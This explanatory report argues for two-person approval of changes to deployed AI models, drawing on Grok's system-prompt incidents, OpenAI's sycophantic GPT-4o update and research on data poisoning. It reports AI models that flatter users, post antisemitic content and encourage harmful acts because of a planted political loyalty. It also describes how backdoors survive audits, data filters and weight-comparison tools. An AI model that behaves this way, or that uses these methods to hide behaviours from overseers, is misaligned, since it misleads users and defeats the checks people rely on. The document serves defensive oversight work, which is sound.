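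### What California requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, the cybersecurity practices they use to protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" probably includes weights that a company keeps private while selling access to the model, though a company could try to read the word more narrowly. The law doesn't require a second approver, and this provision doesn't cover system prompts or serving settings.

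Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Unauthorized modification of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. According to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. If an employee gave a coding model a secret loyalty and colleagues found it before anyone got hurt, the company wouldn't have to report it as unauthorized modification. It might have to report it under another category, for instance if the model had deceived the company in a way that greatly increased the risk of catastrophe. The narrower definition spares the state many minor reports, but it also excludes near misses, which would show whether approval rules were working.

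In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while giving public bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found that outside experts mostly test models and certify particular security measures. Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone checks the companies' wider organizational controls or whether companies follow their own safety frameworks.

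Inspectors found the NSA's unlocked racks by checking on site. An auditor could test an AI developer's approval rule just as directly, by asking an administrator to load an unapproved checkpoint on a serving machine and seeing whether it starts.

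## System prompt edits

The system prompt is the easiest part of a deployed model to change and the easiest to check. An edit of a few words can reach users within minutes. *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues that a rogue employee who wanted to bias a model could do so most easily through the prompt. But the approver can read an added sentence as quickly as the requester can write it.

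The best-documented cases involve Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). Grok also answers questions from its own account on the social network X.

### February 2025: sources about Musk and Trump

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users found a new instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Grok had been naming both men as leading spreaders of misinformation. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

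It isn't clear whether anyone reviewed the edit to Grok's system prompt. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). But The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reported that the review process had missed the edit before a larger update went live. VentureBeat reported that a former xAI engineer publicly asked whether people could change the prompt without review, and that another X user insisted they couldn't.

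If nobody reviewed the edit, a required second approval would probably have stopped it, assuming the approver read the line and felt free to refuse. The line named the company's owner, and Babuschkin called it obviously contrary to xAI's values. If a reviewer missed it, xAI already had a second person, and it would have helped more to show reviewers prompt edits separately from the rest of a large update.

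Babuschkin said the system was working as it should, because users could see the prompt and object. Users caught the problem only after Grok had started following the instruction. The Decoder also pointed out that the prompt contained an instruction never to display it.

### May 2025: South Africa

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone edited the prompt for Grok's account on X. Grok then began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. Some users had asked about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

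xAI said the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that someone had "circumvented" its code review for prompts. It did not name the person or explain how they had done it. When users asked Grok, it produced an instruction to accept the genocide claim as real and to reflect this "even if the query is unrelated." Chatbots can invent such details, a risk that *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* also notes, but the wording fits Grok's behavior.

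Adding another approver to the same process would not have helped, because the person went around the process. A second approval enforced by the machines serving the model would probably have stopped the edit, as long as the person couldn't switch off the check. If Grok reproduced the edit accurately, any attentive reader would have seen the problem. Some critics doubted that a lone employee was responsible, and an approver has much less power to stop a change ordered by an owner.

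In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI promised three remedies:

- further checks to ensure that employees can't change the prompt without review,
- publication of Grok's prompts on GitHub, where anyone could comment on each change, and
- a monitoring team on duty around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems miss.

Only the first would stop a bad edit before release. The other two could shorten the time it stayed live.

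There is little evidence for the claim that xAI then accepted an outsider's edit to the published prompts. In a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage, a commenter sarcastically linked to the third proposed change to the prompts, but didn't describe it or say whether xAI accepted it. Even an accepted edit might not have reached Grok. Willison (2026), a programmer who has followed Grok's prompts closely on his blog, found that xAI updated the public copy by hand, separately from the prompts in use.

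### July 2025: antisemitic replies

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added a line to its public prompt telling Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect," but requiring such claims to be well substantiated (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). A few days later, Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler." Willison at first guessed that this line and another about biased media were responsible.

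xAI blamed different wording. It said that an update to code feeding into the bot, made at about 11 p.m. on July 7, had accidentally brought back obsolete instructions, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." Willison found that this sentence had never appeared in the public prompts, so outsiders had no chance to object to it. The update stayed live for 16 hours, which is a long time for a company that had promised constant monitoring.

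The prompt probably wasn't the whole cause. Another programmer, Ian Bicking, argued that a small prompt change doesn't push other companies' models into Nazism. Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level," according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. Most likely, the wording triggered the replies, but training had left the model unusually easy to trigger. An approver therefore needs to test a prompt edit on the model that will receive it.

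xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed the update. A second approver who read only the new code might have missed old instructions stored in another file. Someone who saw the complete prompt could have found them, but might still have approved them, since they resembled a line that xAI had just added on purpose. Sample answers would have given the approver a much better chance, provided that the test included extremist posts for Grok to respond to.

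### Later incidents and changes of practice

Grok 4, released the same week, had problems that an approver could not have found by reviewing newly added lines in the system prompt. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked what it thought, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions. xAI added instructions to prevent both, then had to add "even when asked" to one of them.

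In January 2026, Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* examined Grok's published safety instructions. The instructions prohibited helping anyone who clearly intended to create child sexual abuse material, but also told Grok to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women. A second approver might have accepted the "good intent" instruction as a way to avoid needless refusals. Tests on ambiguous requests could have shown whether it made Grok too permissive, but the approver would still have needed the authority to reject a policy the company wanted.

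Grok also falsely accused Musk and called for an assassination in August 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). The reported explanation was prompt injection, which means putting instructions into text that the model will read, such as a post on X. If that explanation is right, requiring a second approver for prompt edits would not have prevented the incident, because no employee had edited the prompt.

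xAI's openness about its prompts seems to have lapsed. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited the company with publishing several Grok prompts, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published none for their leading models. By September 2026, SpaceXAI had not updated its public collection of Grok prompts since November 18, 2025. It had released newer models in the meantime, including Grok 4.6, which Tech Dev Notes (2026) recorded as live in August. The public copy is therefore probably out of date. The company did publish the main prompt of its coding agent in July 2026, along with the agent's code.

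An approver at xAI might also have reason to worry about retaliation. Devin Kim, an engineer who reassessed Grok's political bias after the July replies, sued the company in June 2026, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns (Сизов, 2026, *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*).

### Why reading is not enough

The instruction xAI blamed in February 2025 was plainly objectionable, but an instruction that looks sensible can also do harm. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a case. To make its coding assistant less wordy, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task required more detail. The company found no problem in several weeks of internal tests and released the edit on April 16, 2026.

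After users complained about quality, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for two of its models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction about length on April 20. A person reading that instruction would have had little reason to expect it to make the assistant worse at programming.

A prompt edit can also affect other subjects. The day after the South Africa edit, Grok questioned the accepted number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that an instruction to be skeptical of "mainstream narratives" may have caused this too, though xAI had not confirmed it. A prompt instruction to vary gender and ethnicity in pictures of people led Google's Gemini to draw Black and brown Nazi soldiers.

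Small losses of quality are hard to detect. Suppose a model solves 70% of coding tasks with the old prompt and 67% with the new one. If the approver tries 100 separate tasks with each prompt, the standard error of the difference, a measure of chance variation, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100 + 0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 100) ≈ 6.6 percentage points.

That is more than twice the real drop of 3 points. With 2,000 tasks for each prompt, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points, and the drop begins to be distinguishable from noise. Using the same tasks with both prompts reduces the error further, because differences in task difficulty largely cancel out.

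### What to show the approver

The requester should first state the purpose of the edit, so that the approver can see whether the wording goes further than that purpose requires. The approver should then see the complete prompt as well as the new words. Grok's published prompts are templates in which some lines appear only when a feature such as search or memory is on, so one file can produce several prompts. The approver needs to check each version that users will get.

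The approver should then review sample answers from before and after the edit, produced by the exact model that will receive it. The approver should choose the questions and keep them from the requester, who could otherwise write an edit that behaves well only on those. The questions should cover the subject of the edit, contested topics such as elections, wars and vaccines, and ordinary topics. In May 2025, Grok brought up South Africa in so many conversations that a dozen questions about sport or television would probably have exposed the edit responsible.

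Sample answers are less useful for finding rare problems. If an edit causes one bad answer in 1,000, a sample of 200 answers has about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of including none. A staged release provides far more examples. In a service with a million conversations a day, a release to 1% of them would produce about ten bad answers on the first day, although somebody would still have to notice them.

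Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to its coding assistant's prompt. For any change that might make the assistant less capable, it also plans a gradual release and a "soak period," in which the change runs for a while before wider use. Releasing one change at a time may also make problems easier to trace. Three earlier changes affected different users on different dates, and together they looked like a general decline, which made the causes hard to find.

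### One edit under review

Suppose users of a general-purpose assistant complain that it repeats companies' advertising as fact. Priya proposes this line:

> Do not take official statements at face value.

Tom, the approver, notices that "official" covers health agencies and courts as well as companies. He picks 200 questions and asks each one five times with the old prompt and five times with the new one, because answers vary. A separate model flags possible problems without knowing which prompt produced each answer. Tom reads the flagged answers and a random selection of the others, then counts the questions that produced a problem at least once. Priya's line does badly, so she replaces it:

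> Point out when no independent evidence supports a claim about a product.

The change cancels any earlier approval, and Tom repeats the test. These are his invented results:

| Questions | Problem | Old prompt | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 about products | Repeats an unsupported claim | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| 100 on contested topics | Casts doubt on an established fact | 2 | 31 | 2 |
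| 50 on everyday subjects | Raises doubts for no reason | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The first wording fixes most of the product answers but makes the assistant express doubt about vaccine safety and election results. The second works almost as well on product questions without that side effect, so Tom approves it for 1% of conversations.

Two days later, shop owners complain that when they ask for help with an advertisement, the assistant adds warnings about missing evidence to their drafts. None of Tom's questions had asked for an advertisement. Priya restores the old prompt and narrows the line again:

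> When a user asks whether a product works, say whether independent evidence supports the maker's claims.

Tom adds 20 requests for advertisements to his questions and runs the whole test again. This time the drafts contain no warnings, and he approves the new wording for 1% of conversations, then 10%, then all of them.

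## Fine-tune merges and checkpoint swaps

A bank manager can check a payment's amount and account number against an invoice, and the approver of a prompt edit can read the new sentence, but neither method works for a model's weights. A reviewer who compared the old and new checkpoints might see that one number had changed from 0.0132 to 0.0129, but there would be billions of such changes, and none would mean anything on its own. Google (2025) described models as an "uninspectable collection of weights" when it announced software for signing them.

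Tom can still investigate where the weights came from and how the model behaves. He can also make sure the file going into service is the one his colleagues tested.

### What Tom can check before a merge

Suppose Priya has fine-tuned a customer-service assistant on 100,000 example conversations and wants to merge the result. Tom should first find out who supplied the conversations. Companies often buy such data from outside contractors. Souly, Rando and colleagues note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that attackers could infiltrate those contractors, though researchers have studied this route less than the poisoning of public websites. If another AI model wrote some of the conversations, Tom needs to know which model and who controlled it.

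He then needs to see what has changed since the last approved dataset. If hashes show that 96,000 of the conversations are unchanged, he can concentrate on the 4,000 new ones and anything Priya removed.

The training settings include the starting checkpoint, the training code, and how strongly each example changes the weights. In reinforcement learning, they also include the reward signals, which score the model's answers. The starting checkpoint deserves particular care because a backdoor in it can survive further training on clean data.

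Finally, Tom can compare the new and previous models' test results on the same questions. He should include topics the fine-tune wasn't meant to change. If Priya wanted better answers about refunds and the model's answers about elections have also changed, she should be able to explain why.

Someone who wants to hide a behavior can exploit gaps in all of this evidence, especially in the data and the tests.

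### How little poisoned data is enough

Souly and colleagues tested how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

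The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents were enough even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They made up only 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter models. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models harder to poison.

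Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Whether the backdoor worked depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally and did about as well as unpoisoned ones on standard tests, so Tom would have found nothing wrong by comparing the new model with the previous one.

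Reading a sample of the data would not help much either. If 250 of Priya's 100,000 conversations were poisoned and Tom read 200 at random, he would have a 61% chance of seeing none of them. If he read 1,000, he would still have an 8% chance of seeing none. The original training data is far harder to check. The poisoned documents in the experiment averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. Someone who read 10,000 randomly chosen documents of that length would have less than a 2% chance of finding a poisoned one.

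These results don't show that 250 documents could corrupt any commercial model. Gibberish is a simple behavior to teach, and more complex behaviors may need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted at the start would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. But poisoning has worked outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and let users get past the model's safeguards.

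### A secret loyalty that questioning missed

A secret loyalty can be more complex than a backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed response. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained versions of the open model Qwen-2.5 to favor a particular politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to take harmful action. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations meant to activate it, at all three model sizes from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

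Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty with black-box audits, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. They collected 30 answers with each of five techniques, such as asking a model directly about its loyalties or writing the beginning of an answer for it to continue. When the auditors didn't know which politician to ask about, they never detected the loyalty, even if they knew what kind of user activated it. When they knew the politician, direct questions succeeded 10% to 17% of the time.

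Next, they mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and trained three more 7-billion-parameter models. They also had a separate AI model read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rate how worrying each was, from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share of the data | Loyalty appeared when it should | Conversations rated 5 that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 |
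| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 |

The loyalty survived when the poisoned data was diluted to 3.125%. The black-box techniques did even worse on these models, detecting the loyalty at most 3.3% of the time when the auditors knew which politician it favored. Reading the training data worked better, since even the most diluted sample included a poisoned conversation that someone could investigate.

The audits were small. A technique that works 5% of the time has a 21% chance of failing in all 30 attempts. The diluted models also showed the loyalty in only 3 of 300 longer automated audits, where an AI agent played the user. In all three, the agent knew both the politician and the activating condition. This rarity helps explain why the audits failed, but also suggests that the behavior might seldom appear in real use. A better-funded attacker could probably make it more reliable.

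Data monitoring may also work less well when a dataset contains few poisoned examples. Lamerton and Roger reduced the poisoned share by adding more clean data, so the number of poisoned examples stayed large. If only 250 of 100,000 conversations were poisoned, a sample of 100 would have a 22% chance of including one. An AI monitor could read all 100,000, but it gave its top rating to two harmless conversations in the most diluted sample. At that rate, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms, and somebody would have to check them.

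Some poisoned data also looks harmless to any reader. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built an attack that survived 11 defenses applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. The poison remained effective even when the defenders knew exactly how it had entered the dataset. So Tom can't rely on reading the conversations, however carefully. He also needs to control who can supply them, and to treat data from an unknown model as suspect even when every line looks harmless.

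### Tools that compare weights

Tom can't interpret the weights himself, but researchers are developing tools that find patterns in how fine-tuning changed them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several of these tools on backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. One version brought up whales whenever a trigger appeared. The most successful tool subtracts the original weights from the new ones, finds the main directions in which they changed, and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. For the whale model, a good list has "whale" near the top.

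In 11 of 12 settings, this tool's top ten words included one that named the backdoor. But Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for, while Tom would have to notice it in a list of unrelated words. An attacker could also hide the change by rearranging the model's internal units without changing its behavior. Tools that compare the models' outputs or internal activity can withstand that trick but fail against a different one, and no method withstood both.

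A harmless fine-tune can also look suspicious. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained comparison models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. A tool for finding triggers ranked the triggers just as highly in these harmless models, because the models had learned to recognize the trigger even though it had no effect on their answers.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compared each suspect model with several clean fine-tunes of the same original, which avoided some false alarms. The method's top candidate was part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors, in one case from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Guessing the trigger would be impractical, since that vocabulary allows about 6 quintillion four-token phrases. But an attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The models also had only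 a few hundred million parameters, and there is little evidence that the method works on models with more than about a billion.

Cryptographers have also proved that, for some kinds of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights will find. As Khilar points out, these proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. A backdoor installed by fine-tuning on poisoned data may be easier to recover. This gives a developer good reason to accept only weights that its own training system produced, and never a file that an engineer made elsewhere.

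### Identity and soundness in a checkpoint swap

When Priya asks to replace the deployed checkpoint, Tom has to check whether her file is the one the company tested and whether the tested file was sound. A hash and a signature can confirm that it is the same file, but they provide almost no evidence that it is sound.

The comparison also has to cover the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces and gives each piece a number. If someone replaced the tokenizer, the same weights would receive different numbers for the same text and could give different answers. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's signing format, which can include the tokenizer.

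The hashes can also differ for a legitimate reason. Developers often compress a model before release by storing its weights less precisely, so that it runs faster. The compressed file has a different hash from the original and may behave slightly differently. If the company tested only the original, Tom can't use the hash to confirm that the compressed version passed. The simplest remedy is to run the final tests on the compressed file.

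A valid signature on an unsound file gives false reassurance. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the signing format, cites SolarWinds, whose customers installed a malicious software update that carried SolarWinds' genuine signature. Google similarly cautions that a model's signature gives assurance only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

Signatures can provide some evidence of soundness if they also cover the model's history. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has proposed introducing signatures in stages, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). A company first signs its finished models. It then links the signatures into a chain, so that others can trace a model back to the ones it came from, and later adds structured statements about how each model was made. Tom could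 use such a chain to confirm that Priya's file came from an approved starting checkpoint and dataset. He would still need other evidence that the dataset was clean.

Checking identity is still valuable, because swapping a model may be the easiest attack for an insider. Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) argues that putting a secretly loyal model into service could be much easier than poisoning the training of the legitimate one. Better audits wouldn't help, because the replacement would never have gone through one. The note also raises the suspicion that frontier AI companies do not yet reliably prevent such swaps. This suspicion comes from outside the companies, but their published policies do little to dispel it. A second approval that the serving machines enforce addresses this attack directly.

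### Can a second team repeat the training?

A second team could try to check a model's history by training it again from the same data and comparing the results, but two honest runs rarely produce the same weights. Training usually starts from random numbers, and *SciCheck* (2026), a proposal for verifying training runs, explains that different starting points lead to different but equally valid weights. The second team can avoid this by using the same starting checkpoint, but the runs may still diverge because computers round numbers.

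The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it rounds along the way. Suppose it keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding 100 to that gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips do thousands of additions at once and combine them in an order that depends on the hardware. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example in which the same calculation produces 0 on one NVIDIA chip and 0.0020 on another. Over a long training run, such differences accumulate and produce different weights, which have a completely different hash.

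Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) solved this problem for a model with 1.6 billion parameters in *OPEN-1B*. They fixed the order of every addition, the order of the training data and the random numbers, so that different kinds of computer get exactly the same result. An outsider can repeat any training step on an ordinary machine and compare the answer digit for digit. Training took about five times as long as it would have with standard software. Repeating the whole run on one of the six servers they used would take nearly four months, so they propose that many people each check a few steps.

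A fine-tune takes much less computing to repeat. If each of Priya's 100,000 conversations contained 1,000 tokens, one of those servers could process them for a model of this size in about 42 minutes. A model 100 times as large might need around 70 hours of server time if the work grows in proportion. A company could afford that for an important release if it had software like Donaghy's for its own models.

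Random checks take less time. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a training system that keeps a signed record of each update to the weights, with a fingerprint of the weights before and after and a hash of the data used. The system then repeats a random selection of updates to check that they match the record. In a test on a model with 2 billion parameters, this added at most 19% to the training time.

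If an insider had slipped undeclared data into 250 updates and the system repeated 1% of all updates, it would have a 92% chance of checking at least one of the altered ones. The chance would be 1% if the insider had altered only one update. The fast version of the method also depends on a small program that runs on the trainer's computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behavior. That assumption may not hold against an expert insider with full control of the machines.

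*OVIG* (2026), another verification proposal, notes that repeating parts of the training gives more direct evidence than testing the finished model, because tests can miss small, targeted changes. But repetition checks only whether the company followed the declared procedure, so if the poisoned conversations were in the declared dataset, every repeated step would match. Donaghy and colleagues' method lets auditors be sure which data produced a model's biases but, as they acknowledge, doesn't remove those biases.

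### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

A model can also go wrong without an attacker, and several reviewers can all approve it. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, over April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The company had run its usual tests of skills and behavior, and the results generally looked good. It had also given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who had talked with the model said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favorable results. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

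By Sunday the problem was clear, so OpenAI edited the system prompt that night to limit the harm and began restoring the previous model version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI had to keep ChatGPT stable during the change. A small service might be able to restore an old checkpoint in minutes.

The favorable results were less independent than they appeared. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The trial with users also relied partly on those ratings, so OpenAI was judging the update partly by the same kind of feedback it had used to train the model. Adding reviewers who looked at the same ratings would have done little to correct this, just as the extra approvers at Citibank did little to help because they shared the same mistake.

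OpenAI had also tested many adjustments separately before combining them. It initially thought that changes which looked beneficial alone may together have weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while each of two new signals gives the honest answer 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9. If training favors the answer with the higher weighted average, it favors the honest one only when the main signal has more than three-quarters of the total weight. Adding either new signal alone could leave the main signal above that threshold, while adding both could push it below.

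| Weight of each signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main signal 80%, one new signal 20% | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Main signal 60%, each new signal 20% | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Either new signal could pass review by itself, because training would still favor the honest answer. With both signals, training would favor flattery, so an approver who signs off on each adjustment separately also needs to review the combined model.

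The testers who felt uneasy had no power to stop the release. But if five testers each had an absolute veto and independently objected to one good update in ten, they would block 41% of good updates. It would be better to let any tester pause a release until somebody had looked into the concern. At OpenAI, taking a few days to turn "slightly off" into a test for flattery might have exposed the problem before launch. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

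### A job that two people can do

Two people can control what goes into a model's training and which file is deployed much more reliably than they can judge the weights by inspecting them. A developer could therefore require one approval before training and another before release.

Before training, Tom would approve the hashes of the dataset, the starting checkpoint, the code and the settings. The company's training system would accept only those inputs, run the training itself and sign the result, so Priya couldn't substitute weights she had made elsewhere. She could still poison the dataset, which is why the person who supplied new data shouldn't also approve it. Changes to the training system would also need two people.

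Before release, Tom reads the test results, asks whether any tester has put the model on hold, and compares the hash in the test report with the hash of the file. Suppose the hashes don't match. Priya explains that a server failed after the tests and damaged the file, so the training system ran the job again with the same approved inputs. Her explanation is plausible, and the new weights probably behave almost identically, but nobody has tested them, and Tom can't tell by looking whether the difference comes from rounding or from a backdoor. Before approving the new file, he asks the test team to run the full set of tests on it and checks the training system's own record of the second run.

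## Which model changes warrant two people

A second approval takes another person's time, so a company has to decide which changes warrant one. It can ask how many people a change affects, whether anyone can undo it, whether one person could hide it, and how soon harm would show.

### Four criteria

Nuclear weapons are the extreme case for reach and reversibility, because a launch could kill millions of people and nobody could call it back. Banks require dual control for guarantees but rely on a daily count for cash, which shows why delay in detecting a problem matters. The Air Force's no-lone zones address concealment by barring anyone from being in them alone.

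The number of conversations a fault affects grows in proportion to both its reach and the delay before anyone notices it. If an assistant has a million conversations a day, a fault that users notice within an hour affects about 42,000 of them, while one that nobody notices for 90 days affects 90 million. Releasing the change to 1% of users first would cut either number by a factor of 100, whereas noticing the fault within an hour instead of after 90 days would cut the number by a factor of 2,160. Almost every change to a production model reaches all its users anyway, so delay and concealment distinguish dangerous changes from safe ones better than reach does.

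Restoring an old file doesn't take back the answers the model gave in the meantime. The restoration can also go badly. In 2012 the British bank NatWest had to reverse a faulty software upgrade, and *Banking and Bookkeeping* reports that 6.5 million customers had disrupted service for several weeks. A company should count a change as reversible only if it has practiced reversing it.

The table applies the criteria to eight changes. The verdicts are original judgments, not rules that any developer or regulator has published.

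| Change | Reach | Can the company undo it? | When would harm show? | Could one person hide it? | Verdict (own judgment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt typo | All users | Yes | Quickly, if at all | No | One person and an automatic check |
| Prompt instruction on a contested topic | All users | The prompt, but not the answers | Hours to months | Partly | Two people |
| Safety filter setting | All users | The setting, but not what the model gave away | Perhaps never | Yes | Two people to loosen it, one to tighten it |
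| Research-only fine-tune | A few employees | Yes | Slowly | Yes | One person, if the model stays out of production |
| Production fine-tune merge | All users | The weights, but not their effects | Perhaps months | Yes | Two people, before training and before release |
| Checkpoint swap | All users | The weights, but not their effects | Perhaps months | Yes | Two people |
| Rollback to an approved checkpoint | All users | Yes | Quickly | No | One person, with review the next day |
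| Change to the approval rules | Everyone a later change reaches | The rule, but not what it let through | When someone exploits it | Yes | Two people, one from another team |

Correcting "recieve" to "receive" in a prompt doesn't need a second person's approval, but the person making the edit shouldn't decide whether it's only a typo, because changing one letter, as in "now" to "not", can reverse an instruction. Software could make that decision, allowing an edit without a second person's approval only if it replaces a word that isn't in the dictionary with a similar one that is. Someone could still plant a misspelling in an approved line and later "correct" it to a different word, so a colleague should skim the corrections once a week. All other prompt edits should go to an approver, even those on uncontroversial subjects. Anthropic's limit on the length of answers looked harmless but made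 its coding assistant worse.

**Contested topics.** Users noticed the Grok edit on South Africa within hours because it was so crude. A milder slant on an election might go unnoticed until after the vote. Tom can easily read the edit, but he needs sample answers to see its effect. He should come from outside Priya's team in case its members share her politics.

Loosening a safety filter should require two people. A filter may give each request a danger score and block those above a threshold, so raising one number in a settings file can let dangerous requests through. The people sending those requests won't complain, and the company may learn of the change only after someone has used the answers to do harm. If the filter becomes too strict, ordinary users will complain the same day, so one person should be able to tighten it, just as one person can stop a model.

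Research-only fine-tunes should not need a second person's approval. Researchers may make dozens a week, and requiring approval for each would slow them down for little benefit. This exemption depends on the serving machines rejecting these models and on keeping their output away from production, because *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* warns that a rogue employee or model could poison the training data and evaluations that internal models help to produce. Some research versions also lack the public model's safety training and will help with nearly anything, so a second person should approve access to those.

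**Fine-tune merges and checkpoint swaps** can both carry a hidden behavior that no one can find by reading the weights. They are also much less frequent than prompt edits, so a company can spend days on each.

A rollback restores a checkpoint that two people approved when it first went into service, and the hash shows that it hasn't changed. The engineer should also restore the prompt, filters and settings that went with it, or users will get a combination that nobody has tested.

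**Approval rules.** Someone who can remove the need for approval can then make every other change on the list alone. A change to these rules should require a second person and a day's notice to all approvers, so that a third person can object before it takes effect.

### Every system, sensitive operations, or executives too

In 2023, Anthropic took the broadest published position, calling for two-party control of every system behind frontier models. The company cited similar rules in manufacturing, food, medicine and finance, and suggested that governments could make its recommended practices a condition of their contracts with AI companies. The best argument for covering everything is that an attacker will look for whatever the rule leaves out. Also, nobody can list in advance every setting that might alter a model's answers, and under a universal rule a requester has no reason to pass off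 a serious change as a minor one.

Under Anthropic's version of the two-person rule, a coworker approves temporary access to a system, not each change. This makes the rule less burdensome than it sounds, because an engineer could make a dozen edits during one period of access. However, the coworker may never see those edits.

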